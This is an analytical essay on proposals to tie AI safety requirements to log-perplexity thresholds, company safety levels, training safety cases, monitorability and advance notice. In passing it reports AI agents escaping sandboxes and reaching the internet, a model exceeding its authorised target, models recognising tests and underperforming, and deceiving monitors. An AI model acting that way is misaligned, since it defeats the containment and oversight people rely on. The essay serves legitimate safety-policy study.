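| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently and became the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step written reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
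| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name |

Between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, the typical probability assigned to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose only from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki nevertheless expects another set of new abilities as models approach 0.70, possibly ones that developers have no tests for.

He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone first uses such a model. He also proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". An industry standard would set a first limit and specify what developers had to achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, so the first criterion would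 be how well people can understand and monitor models. He hopes that agreement on the first limit would lead to a common framework for later ones.

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose any number as the first limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that he also doesn't specify what the safety milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Of the five parts of a schedule, the proposal has only a candidate for the trigger and an example of a requirement.

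Pachocki wants agreement soon because he thinks AI may speed up research on pretraining itself. He cites mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, after the upgrade to about 0.76, answers started arriving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

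If he is right about the risk, limits on log-perplexity have an advantage over compute thresholds, because they still apply when people or AI models find a way to train the same model with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural metric to build limits around.

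A developer could also plan for such a limit. From small trial runs it can estimate, before it commits its chips, whether the next large run will end above or below 0.70, and so whether the requirement will apply. But it can't estimate which abilities will come with that score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety efforts, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's graph. The rule-maker would therefore have to write the requirement without knowing which abilities it needed to address.

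### Comparing one developer with another

Pachocki lists four weaknesses, the first of which is that developers use different test texts and training data. David Manheim pointed out on the day of the proposal that developers also split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's score is an average per token, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

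In an invented example, Developer A's model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 per token and uses 1.3 tokens per word, while Developer B's has 0.62 and uses 1.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives a loss per word of 0.988 for A and 0.992 for B, so the models predict text almost equally well. Yet under a limit of 0.70 per token, only B would have to stop.

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. The arithmetic supports the second point, since a limit of 0.91 per word would stop A at 0.70 per token and B at about 0.57. For code, where it is unclear what counts as a word, the rule could count characters or bytes. Manheim's remaining complaint is about how the offer looks to competitors. He thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain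 why its rule needs changing to be fair.

Differences in data are harder to remove. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a code test than an equally capable model trained on more prose. Pachocki concedes that even within OpenAI's own series, predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The test text is also OpenAI's private code, so competitors can't use it unless OpenAI shares it, and any company that has a copy might train on it, deliberately or by accident. An outside body could keep a secret test and run it on every company's base models, but it would need access to models that companies guard closely.

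Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, thinks companies should publish their scores even if nobody can compare them yet, because at first the change from one model to the next within a company matters most. A rule-maker could therefore set each limit as a percentage below a developer's current score. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is 8 percent, and the same percentage takes B from 0.62 to 0.57, so the number of tokens per word doesn't affect the percentage. But a company that started behind its competitors would then have to stop at a weaker model than theirs, which it would be unlikely to accept.

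### Spacing the limits

Pachocki also lists as a weakness that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable however good the model is. The loss is therefore the text's own unpredictability, called its entropy, plus the model's remaining error, and only that error can shrink.

This makes successive limits difficult to space. Suppose developers agree on limits of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. If the entropy is 0.30, the remaining error at the three limits is 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, so each step removes a little over a tenth of it. If the entropy is 0.60, the remaining error is 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the first step removes a third of it and the second removes half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability,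 and nobody could predict how much larger they would be.

Limits also give developers a new reason to cheat. Companies normally want their models to score as well as possible on tests, but under a limit they would want a slightly worse score. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. A developer might flatten the model's probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, the probability of the right one might drop from 90 to 75 percent, which raises the loss on it from 0.11 to 0.29. The right token would still be the more likely one, and the developer could undo the change when it deploys the model.

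An inspector with access to the model could find that trick by rescaling the probabilities. It would be harder to show that a developer had deliberately left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and planned to add them later. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test text would be easy, though he thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. He is probably right about accidental gaming, since a company can't get much better at predicting varied, unseen text without building a better model. Guarding against a developer that deliberately makes its model score worse requires a secret test text and an inspector.

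### OpenAI's curve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Pachocki also admits that the score leaves out advances made after pretraining, which is the most serious of the four weaknesses. OpenAI's own models show how large this omission can be. Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing that GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's, although almost three years separated them.

The models changed a lot over those years. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest GPT-5.2 model, solved a simple version of an open problem in statistical learning theory without hints from humans. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes training its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This training doesn't lower the base model's loss. Mowshowitz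 concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was of this kind, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model.

If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below 0.85 without better monitoring, then on this reading of the graph OpenAI could have built every model up to GPT-5.2 without reaching the limit, except perhaps GPT-4.5. That model disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which helps explain why the curve stayed flat. The limit might therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the better models that followed it.

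The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a vocabulary about twice as large, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the change reduced the number of tokens by 5 percent, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement could look like none. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data. Such an artefact would make Pachocki's measure look better as a record of pretraining. It would also mean that OpenAI, which proposed a common scale, had trouble keeping its scale consistent across its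 own series of models.

Pachocki has a reasonable answer to the flat stretch. He says GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. If the later abilities were latent at 0.91, the score did reflect them, but years before anyone developed them. On this view, a perplexity limit covers what a base model could become, and the requirement at each step should be strict enough for that. But in 2023 no rule-maker could have known what abilities three years of further training would produce in a model like GPT-4, or written safety requirements to match.

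Later evidence supports Pachocki more strongly. Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 on, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and the breakthroughs in mathematics followed a change of base model. Raschka is fascinated by how well log-perplexity still tracks perceived performance. But Pachocki matched abilities to scores after the fact, using a handful of models from one company. Nearly anything that improved between 2022 and 2026, including the number of chips OpenAI owned, would correlate with growing abilities. A better test would compare models with the same score but different later training. Mowshowitz reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as scoring about the same, yet few people would treat them as equally capable. Log-perplexity seems to be a good measure of one ingredient of capability, but for almost three years another ingredient changed more.

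### Adding other measurements

Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room to supplement the perplexity score, but some critics would replace it altogether. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that the score can't show what an AI agent will do with access to somebody's accounts. O’Shei would instead test whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers made the related point that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, but he values it because it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

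Only those of O'Shei's tests that measure capability, such as whether a model completes a dangerous task, would work as triggers. Whether a model stays within its permissions is a matter of behaviour, which can improve while capability grows. In a test that OpenAI built after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. One company test is weak evidence that Astra is safe. If good behaviour kept a model below the threshold, the strictest requirements might never apply to the most capable models. Results like these are better used to show that a developer has met a requirement.

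How a rule-maker combines capability tests with perplexity matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose a step begins only when a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 or less and passes a test for a dangerous ability. A model like GPT-5.2 would not trigger the step, whatever its abilities, because its base model would not meet the perplexity condition. Averaging the two measurements has a similar fault, since a middling score on one can offset an alarming result on the other.

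An either-or rule works better. The step begins when the base model reaches 0.70 or the model passes any of the agreed tests, whichever comes first. The tests can detect gains from reinforcement learning, and the perplexity limit applies even if the model has a new ability that no test covers. The perplexity limit also helps when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, since the evaluator scores a base model on ordinary text. The rule will cause some false alarms. For example, a large but unimpressive model like GPT-4.5 might have to meet requirements written for something more dangerous.

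An either-or rule would still miss abilities that come from later training and that nobody tests for. Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI meant to allow unlimited post-training under a perplexity limit. The either-or rule would allow it until a model passed one of the tests, so developers would have to repeat the tests after each substantial round of training. They would also have to agree on the tests. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

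Stein-Perlman objects more broadly that companies would keep improving their training methods under any limit on models, so progress could jump when the limit ended, much as it could after a freeze on compute. Successive limits would help, because developers could advance only to the next limit before stopping again, but this works only while every leading company stays in the agreement and if the limits are close enough together.

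An either-or rule only partly helps a developer plan. The developer can use its small trial runs to estimate which future base model will reach 0.70, and therefore the latest point at which the stricter step will begin. But the step could begin a generation earlier if reinforcement learning gives the current model an ability on the list. A careful developer would prepare for the earlier date, and would probably have to start preparing before it had a model to test.

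## What a developer has to show at each step

Once a trigger applies, the requirements on the developer can range from telling the government about a planned run to getting its permission. A legislature can write the lighter requirements years ahead, but the heavier ones are harder to write because they call for evidence of safety that researchers may not yet know how to produce.

### From notification to prior approval

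*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how each of four duties that governments had already begun to place on developers might become stricter as models improve.

| Subject | First duty | Later duty | Strictest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Notify the government of the planned run | Submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case | Get a regulator's approval before the run |
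| Security | Tell the government how the company protects the run and the model's weights | Meet stricter, codified security standards | Withstand attacks by states |
| Data centres | Report large data centres and large foreign computing jobs | Give auditors detailed, anonymised usage reports | Admit inspectors |
| Release | Share the results of the company's own tests | Let independent bodies test the model | Get a regulator's approval before release |

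Under notification alone, a developer only has to tell the government that a run is coming. Even that is an improvement, since governments used to find out about most new models when the developer announced them. If a risk assessment is also required, the developer has to describe what abilities it expects the model to have, how it will secure the model and how it plans to test it. Outside assessors might comment on the plan. Under prior approval, a regulator can refuse to let the run go ahead. Belfield compares this to rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which can't proceed until a regulator is satisfied that the risks are low.

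In the invented example, a developer plans a run of 10²⁸ operations for July 2028. If the developer only has to notify the government, it can send the form in June. If a regulator needs four months to consider an application, the developer has to submit its case by the start of March, with no finished model to test. It can offer results from smaller models and forecasts for the large one, but developers are bad at forecasting what a model will be able to do. The case would probably be strongest on things the developer controls, such as its security and which findings would make it stop the run.

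Weight security is the easiest of Belfield's four subjects to plan for, because RAND, an American research institute, has published definitions of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the top levels are meant to stop states. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, and he expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels. A legislature could still require SL3 at one step and SL5 at a later one, and developers could start working toward both immediately.

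Protecting weights from a hostile state probably costs far more than applying for approval, even though it counts as a "lighter" requirement. The order from notification to approval therefore ranks requirements by how much power they give the government, not by how much they cost. Belfield also doesn't specify when each duty should become stricter. He writes that this could happen over time as capabilities and risks rise, so a developer would know the order of the steps but not what triggers them.

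### Anthropic's safety levels

Company policies do attach requirements to triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the first. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use when they handle dangerous germs. The original levels were roughly these:

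| Level | Models at this level | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | No special measures |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, but give little help beyond what a search engine offers | Test for dangerous abilities, train the model to refuse harmful requests, publish information about it and secure its weights |
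| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited degree | Protect the weights much more strongly, and don't deploy the model if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to run tests at ASL-2, and at ASL-3 it also promised to withhold from customers any model that failed them.

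Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help with weapons enough to need them, but it had not confirmed this. Its staff had known the outline of the requirement for twenty months, which was enough time to build filters for weapons-related conversations and tighten security, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems to make the model's weights harder to steal unnoticed.

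The table left ASL-4 undefined, but Anthropic promised to define it before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. A developer that kept this promise would always know the definition of the level above the one it was working on. ASL-3 was published twenty months before it was first used. If levels came that far apart, the developer would have generous notice, but it would have less if models improved faster.

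By the spring of 2025, before the promise came due, Anthropic had replaced it with a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in groups. In March 2025 it named some further thresholds, including one for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but left their details for a future update. When it released Claude Opus 4 two months later, its staff and competitors could read which weapons capability would trigger the next set of safeguards, but not what those safeguards would have to include.

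The explanation justifies setting separate levels for each ability. A model may become dangerous in biology long before it can do AI research alone, and a single level for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But it doesn't justify giving developers less notice, because Anthropic could have kept its promise for each ability separately. For example, it could have defined the next requirement for biology before it trained a model that reached the current one. Anthropic may simply have found that it couldn't yet write the ASL-4 safeguards.

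Anthropic wrote the requirement for one threshold without specifying a technique or test score, so it could publish the requirement without knowing how to meet it. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports and removed its pledge to pause.

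### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published two successive capability levels together in its 2025 framework. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. This is more permissive than the 2023 version, under which OpenAI would have stopped developing a Critical model until it had reduced the risk.

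These requirements cover more steps than Anthropic's ASL-3 but in less detail. Anthropic described the attackers its security had to withstand and the testers its model had to hold up against, while OpenAI's main requirement depends on what the company considers sufficient at the time.

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning for the lower risk level. It was assuming that its new models could pose a high risk, training them to respond safely to harmful requests, and setting up a council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Less than eight months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

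By then OpenAI had known for sixteen months, from its own framework, that a Critical model would need safeguards during development, but it still had to pause the Astra jobs that fell short of its new security standard. Sixteen months' notice of such a vague requirement wasn't enough to have the safeguards ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the framework was outdated. A more detailed framework might not have prevented the rush, though, because the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had also exposed weaknesses that nobody at the company had planned for.

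The August statement was far more specific. OpenAI would monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also monitor all other use of Astra that involved tools. Staff would have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was a false alarm, and would otherwise have to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer that knew this figure a year ahead could set aside one extra chip for every five running those models.

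OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run the longest, holding it while the company trained and tested smaller models and gathered more evidence that they behaved as intended. In practice, the largest run had to meet a higher standard than smaller ones. But OpenAI tied its stricter standards to capability and did not announce a rule that they rise with the size of a run. It also did not publish how much evidence it would need before starting the largest run.

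### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is one way to specify what counts as enough evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this kind of argument to safety-critical industries, where it supports the deployment of a system in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic sketched such arguments in 2024 and expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably not achievable, but wanted an argument that others could check, ideally ending with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

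OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be good enough to count as a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers did not design.

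Reinforcement learning needs its own case because the model may be acting in the world during training, running programs and using tools, before anyone has finished making it behave well. OpenAI's guidelines cover three groups of safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

- Alignment training makes harmful behaviour less likely. Developers should check their training tasks, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test.
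- Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. Developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated environments, using versions of the model taken from the run itself.
- Monitoring detects what gets past the other two. Developers should watch runs live, alert a person on call, and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

An invented calculation shows how the groups might combine in a case. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training leaves the model inclined to break out, a 5 percent chance that containment fails if it tries, and a 5 percent chance that monitoring misses an attempt. If these chances are independent, the risk that the model gets out unnoticed is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 4,000. But a model clever enough to beat the containment may also be good at avoiding notice. If monitoring misses half of the attempts that get through, the risk is 0.10 × 0.05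 × 0.50, or 1 in 400. The developer's estimate of the total risk can therefore be ten times too low even if its test results for each safeguard are accurate. Reviewers would have to attack both the safeguards and the argument that they fail independently.

OpenAI's requirement comes later in development than the risk assessment Belfield proposes. By then the developer has a base model that it can test, so its case needs fewer forecasts, but it has already used months of computing on that model. The guidelines stop at the end of reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external use of the finished model.

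Legal duties tend to start later still. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models deployed externally, and to internal models only in certain cases where they might get around oversight. OpenAI also wants new legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Those requirements could include the training safety case.

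According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external use. OpenAI decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. Its internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Under Belfield's strictest duties, an official with no stake in the product would decide. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought a company that fully implemented them would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

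### Monitorability as the first criterion

OpenAI wants the criteria for the first common threshold to focus on monitorability, which it defines elsewhere as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it is going to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because much of the other evidence depends on it. When a model behaves well in a test, a reviewer wants to know whether it would also have behaved well outside the test, or did so because it noticed that people were watching. The model's reasoning is one of the few places to look for the answer. A monitorable model isn't necessarily safe, though, since it could describe a harmful plan in plain words and then carry it out.

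Competitors might also agree to it. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Pachocki, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which presents written reasoning as an opportunity for safety that developers could lose. The paper suggests that researchers across the leading companies think the property is worth protecting, though it doesn't commit their employers to protecting it.

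A schedule would also need a way to measure monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a metric and three kinds of evaluation in *Monitoring Monitorability*, so a standards body could in principle require a minimum score at a given step. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile and could change with the training procedure, the data, or further scaling. A developer might therefore meet the requirement comfortably with one model and fail it with the next, even with better monitoring software. It would have to keep measuring during the run, and might have to give up a training method that made the model better at its tasks but harder to monitor.

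Pachocki's example milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, is more demanding. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he expects the most common alignment checks to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of being trained or evaluated. A minimum score from today's monitors might then mean less with each generation of models.

Before a developer could plan for the milestone, its wording would have to make much clearer what counts as a successor and who has to reach the milestone. A company eager to continue could present a slightly better version of its present monitor as the successor, while a cautious reviewer might insist on something that works on different principles. If one company's success lifts the limit for everybody, all of them gain when that company publishes its method. But if each company has to reach the milestone alone, the inventor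 has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, because it can train larger models while its competitors wait.

### Requirements for methods not yet invented

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows why it is hard to name safeguards in advance. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 his team first saw results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. A standards body writing in early 2023 could hardly have required developers to monitor the reasoning of models that nobody had yet trained at scale. Three years later, this monitoring is central to OpenAI's safeguards, and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, is already looking for a method to replace it.

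A list of required tests can quickly become incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A schedule of required tests written a year earlier would have left out these new evaluations.

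A rule-maker can respond by changing what the requirement specifies. The requirement can name a method the developer must use, a result it must achieve, or a claim it must prove. The following examples could all apply to the invented July 2028 run, with the requirement published at the start of 2027.

| The rule specifies | Example | What the developer knows in 2027 | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
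| A method | Train with no live internet access | Exactly what to build | The model finds another way out, or a better method appears |
| A result | Monitors catch at least 99 percent of planted violations | The target, but perhaps not how to reach it | Planted violations differ from real ones |
| A burden of proof | Convince reviewers that the risk of serious harm is acceptably low | That it must persuade them, but not what they will accept | Reviewers accept a weak argument, or reject every argument |

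Requiring specific methods gives developers the most certainty. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and a company that learned of a rule requiring this eighteen months ahead could redesign its data centres just once. But a developer can follow such a rule and still have an unsafe run. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models. A company that complied with a 2025 schedule requiring only isolation could still have been exposed to a similar attack.

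Requiring developers to show results leaves them free to find better methods. They can also work out beforehand how much testing a target will take. If a monitor catches every violation that testers plant, the testers need to plant about 300 to be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 in 100 violations of that kind. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Tightening the target tenfold at the next step therefore makes the test about ten times as long. Developers can budget for that years ahead, though they can't be nearly as sure that their monitors will pass.

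A developer that misses a required result does not necessarily lose the whole run. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within what users had authorised. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the company hopes to train the same base model again with further reinforcement learning. A developer in that position loses some months of later training but keeps the pretrained model. Developers can therefore accept a required result much more easily after pretraining than as a condition for starting it.

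A burden of proof is the only one of the three that can cover methods nobody has invented and dangers nobody has described. If researchers discover in 2028 that models can deceive the monitors, the developer has to address the discovery in its case, and nobody has to amend the rule. This flexibility also makes a burden of proof the hardest to plan for. The developer knows in 2027 that it will need staff to write the case and time for reviewers to challenge it, but it can't know whether the case will succeed. Reviewers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their earlier decisions, with reasons, and by commenting on a draft before the developer commits its chips to the training run.

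Pachocki's milestone has some of the drawbacks of both a result and a burden of proof. Developers don't have a measurable target, as they would with a test score, and they can't meet the requirement by arguing that some other safeguard makes the run safe enough. They have to wait for an invention, and nobody can predict when it will come. A minimum level of performance would be easier to plan for. It might require that monitors, whatever method they use, detect hidden misbehaviour in models that deliberately conceal their reasons.

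The best form probably depends on how far away the step is. A standards body could specify methods and results for the next step, where it knows roughly what works, and only a burden of proof for the step after that. It could promise to replace that burden with specific results a fixed time before the later step applies. Anthropic's 2023 promise had a similar purpose, but its deadline was when training reached the preceding level. If levels arrived about eight months apart, as High and Critical did for OpenAI's cyber capabilities, developers would have about eight months to prepare. A minimum of eighteen months' notice would give them longer. But if researchers hadn't developed a good enough test when the notice was due, the body would have to postpone the step, keep the burden of proof, or publish a test it didn't trust.

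## The argument that advance notice lets developers plan

Safeguards take time to build. A developer that learns of a requirement early should therefore have a better safeguard ready when it needs one, and lose less money, than a developer that learns of it late. This is the main argument for announcing requirements in advance, and it has four premises:

1. Safeguards take long enough to build that early notice changes what developers build.
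2. The announced step is specific enough to build toward.
3. Developers believe that somebody will apply it.
4. It binds their rivals too.

Advance notice would matter little if a safeguard took only a week to build. Notice gives developers time to prepare, but they have little reason to do so if they can't tell what a step will require or doubt that anyone will apply it. A company that prepares may also fall behind if its rivals are exempt.

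### When preparing is worth the money

Suppose a regulator announces that, starting in twelve months, no company may release a new model without a certain safeguard. The safeguard costs $200 million and takes a year to build. A company plans to release a model on the day the rule takes effect. Suppose it doesn't build the safeguard beforehand. If the regulator catches this, the company has to build the safeguard then and release the model a year late, which costs $500 million in total, including $300 million in lost sales. If the regulator doesn't enforce the rule, the company pays nothing.

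Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance of enforcement. Preparing costs $200 million, while not preparing costs $500 million × *p* on average. The company therefore builds the safeguard only if it thinks enforcement is more than 40 percent likely. This assumes the safeguard has no other value to the company. If it also protected trade secrets worth $50 million, the threshold would fall to 30 percent.

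Now suppose the regulator gives only three months' notice. A company that starts at once finishes nine months after the planned release. If the regulator enforces the rule, the company loses $25 million in sales a month, or $225 million in total, on top of the cost of the safeguard. Starting at once saves money only if 200 + 225*p* is less than 500*p*, so *p* must be above 73 percent.

| Notice | Chance of enforcement needed to start at once | Delay to the release if the rule is enforced |
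|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40% | None |
| 9 months | 47% | 3 months |
| 6 months | 57% | 6 months |
| 3 months | 73% | 9 months |

Short notice can also change which safeguard the company chooses. Suppose it could spend $30 million on a quick patch that takes three months and has an even chance of satisfying the regulator. If enforcement is certain, the patch costs $280 million on average. With a year's notice, the full safeguard is cheaper at $200 million, but with three months' notice it costs $425 million including lost sales, so the company buys the patch.

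Even with a full year's notice, though, the company would prefer the patch to the better safeguard unless it thought the chance of enforcement was above 68 percent.

### How long safeguards take

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped frontier work in 2026 without a published schedule. These were the main stops:

| Work that stopped | Reason | Length | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
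| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be critical in cybersecurity | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
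| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

These stops seem at first to count against the premise that safeguards take a long time. If OpenAI could repair its defences in 11 days, it had little need for a year's notice.

But OpenAI did only part of the work during its two-week pause in the summer. It fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then had to check each kind of work individually before resuming it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest runs were still on hold. They restarted ten days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

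The August repairs also left gaps, and the research model reached the internet in September. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and found their own way to the live internet. A company with a year to prepare could have run several rounds of such attacks and repairs before its most capable model was in training.

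It might not have found the same flaws, however. One was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, but no one knew it was a security problem until OpenAI's agents found that it was. Agents from a year earlier might have missed it, in which case a year's notice would have helped little with this part of the work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. Some of the best tools for securing a frontier model seem to become available at about the same time as the model.

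Other work doesn't depend on better models. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 others. Any company can hire people and separate its networks a year in advance. The premise therefore holds best for buildings, computing clusters and staff, and less well for finding software flaws.

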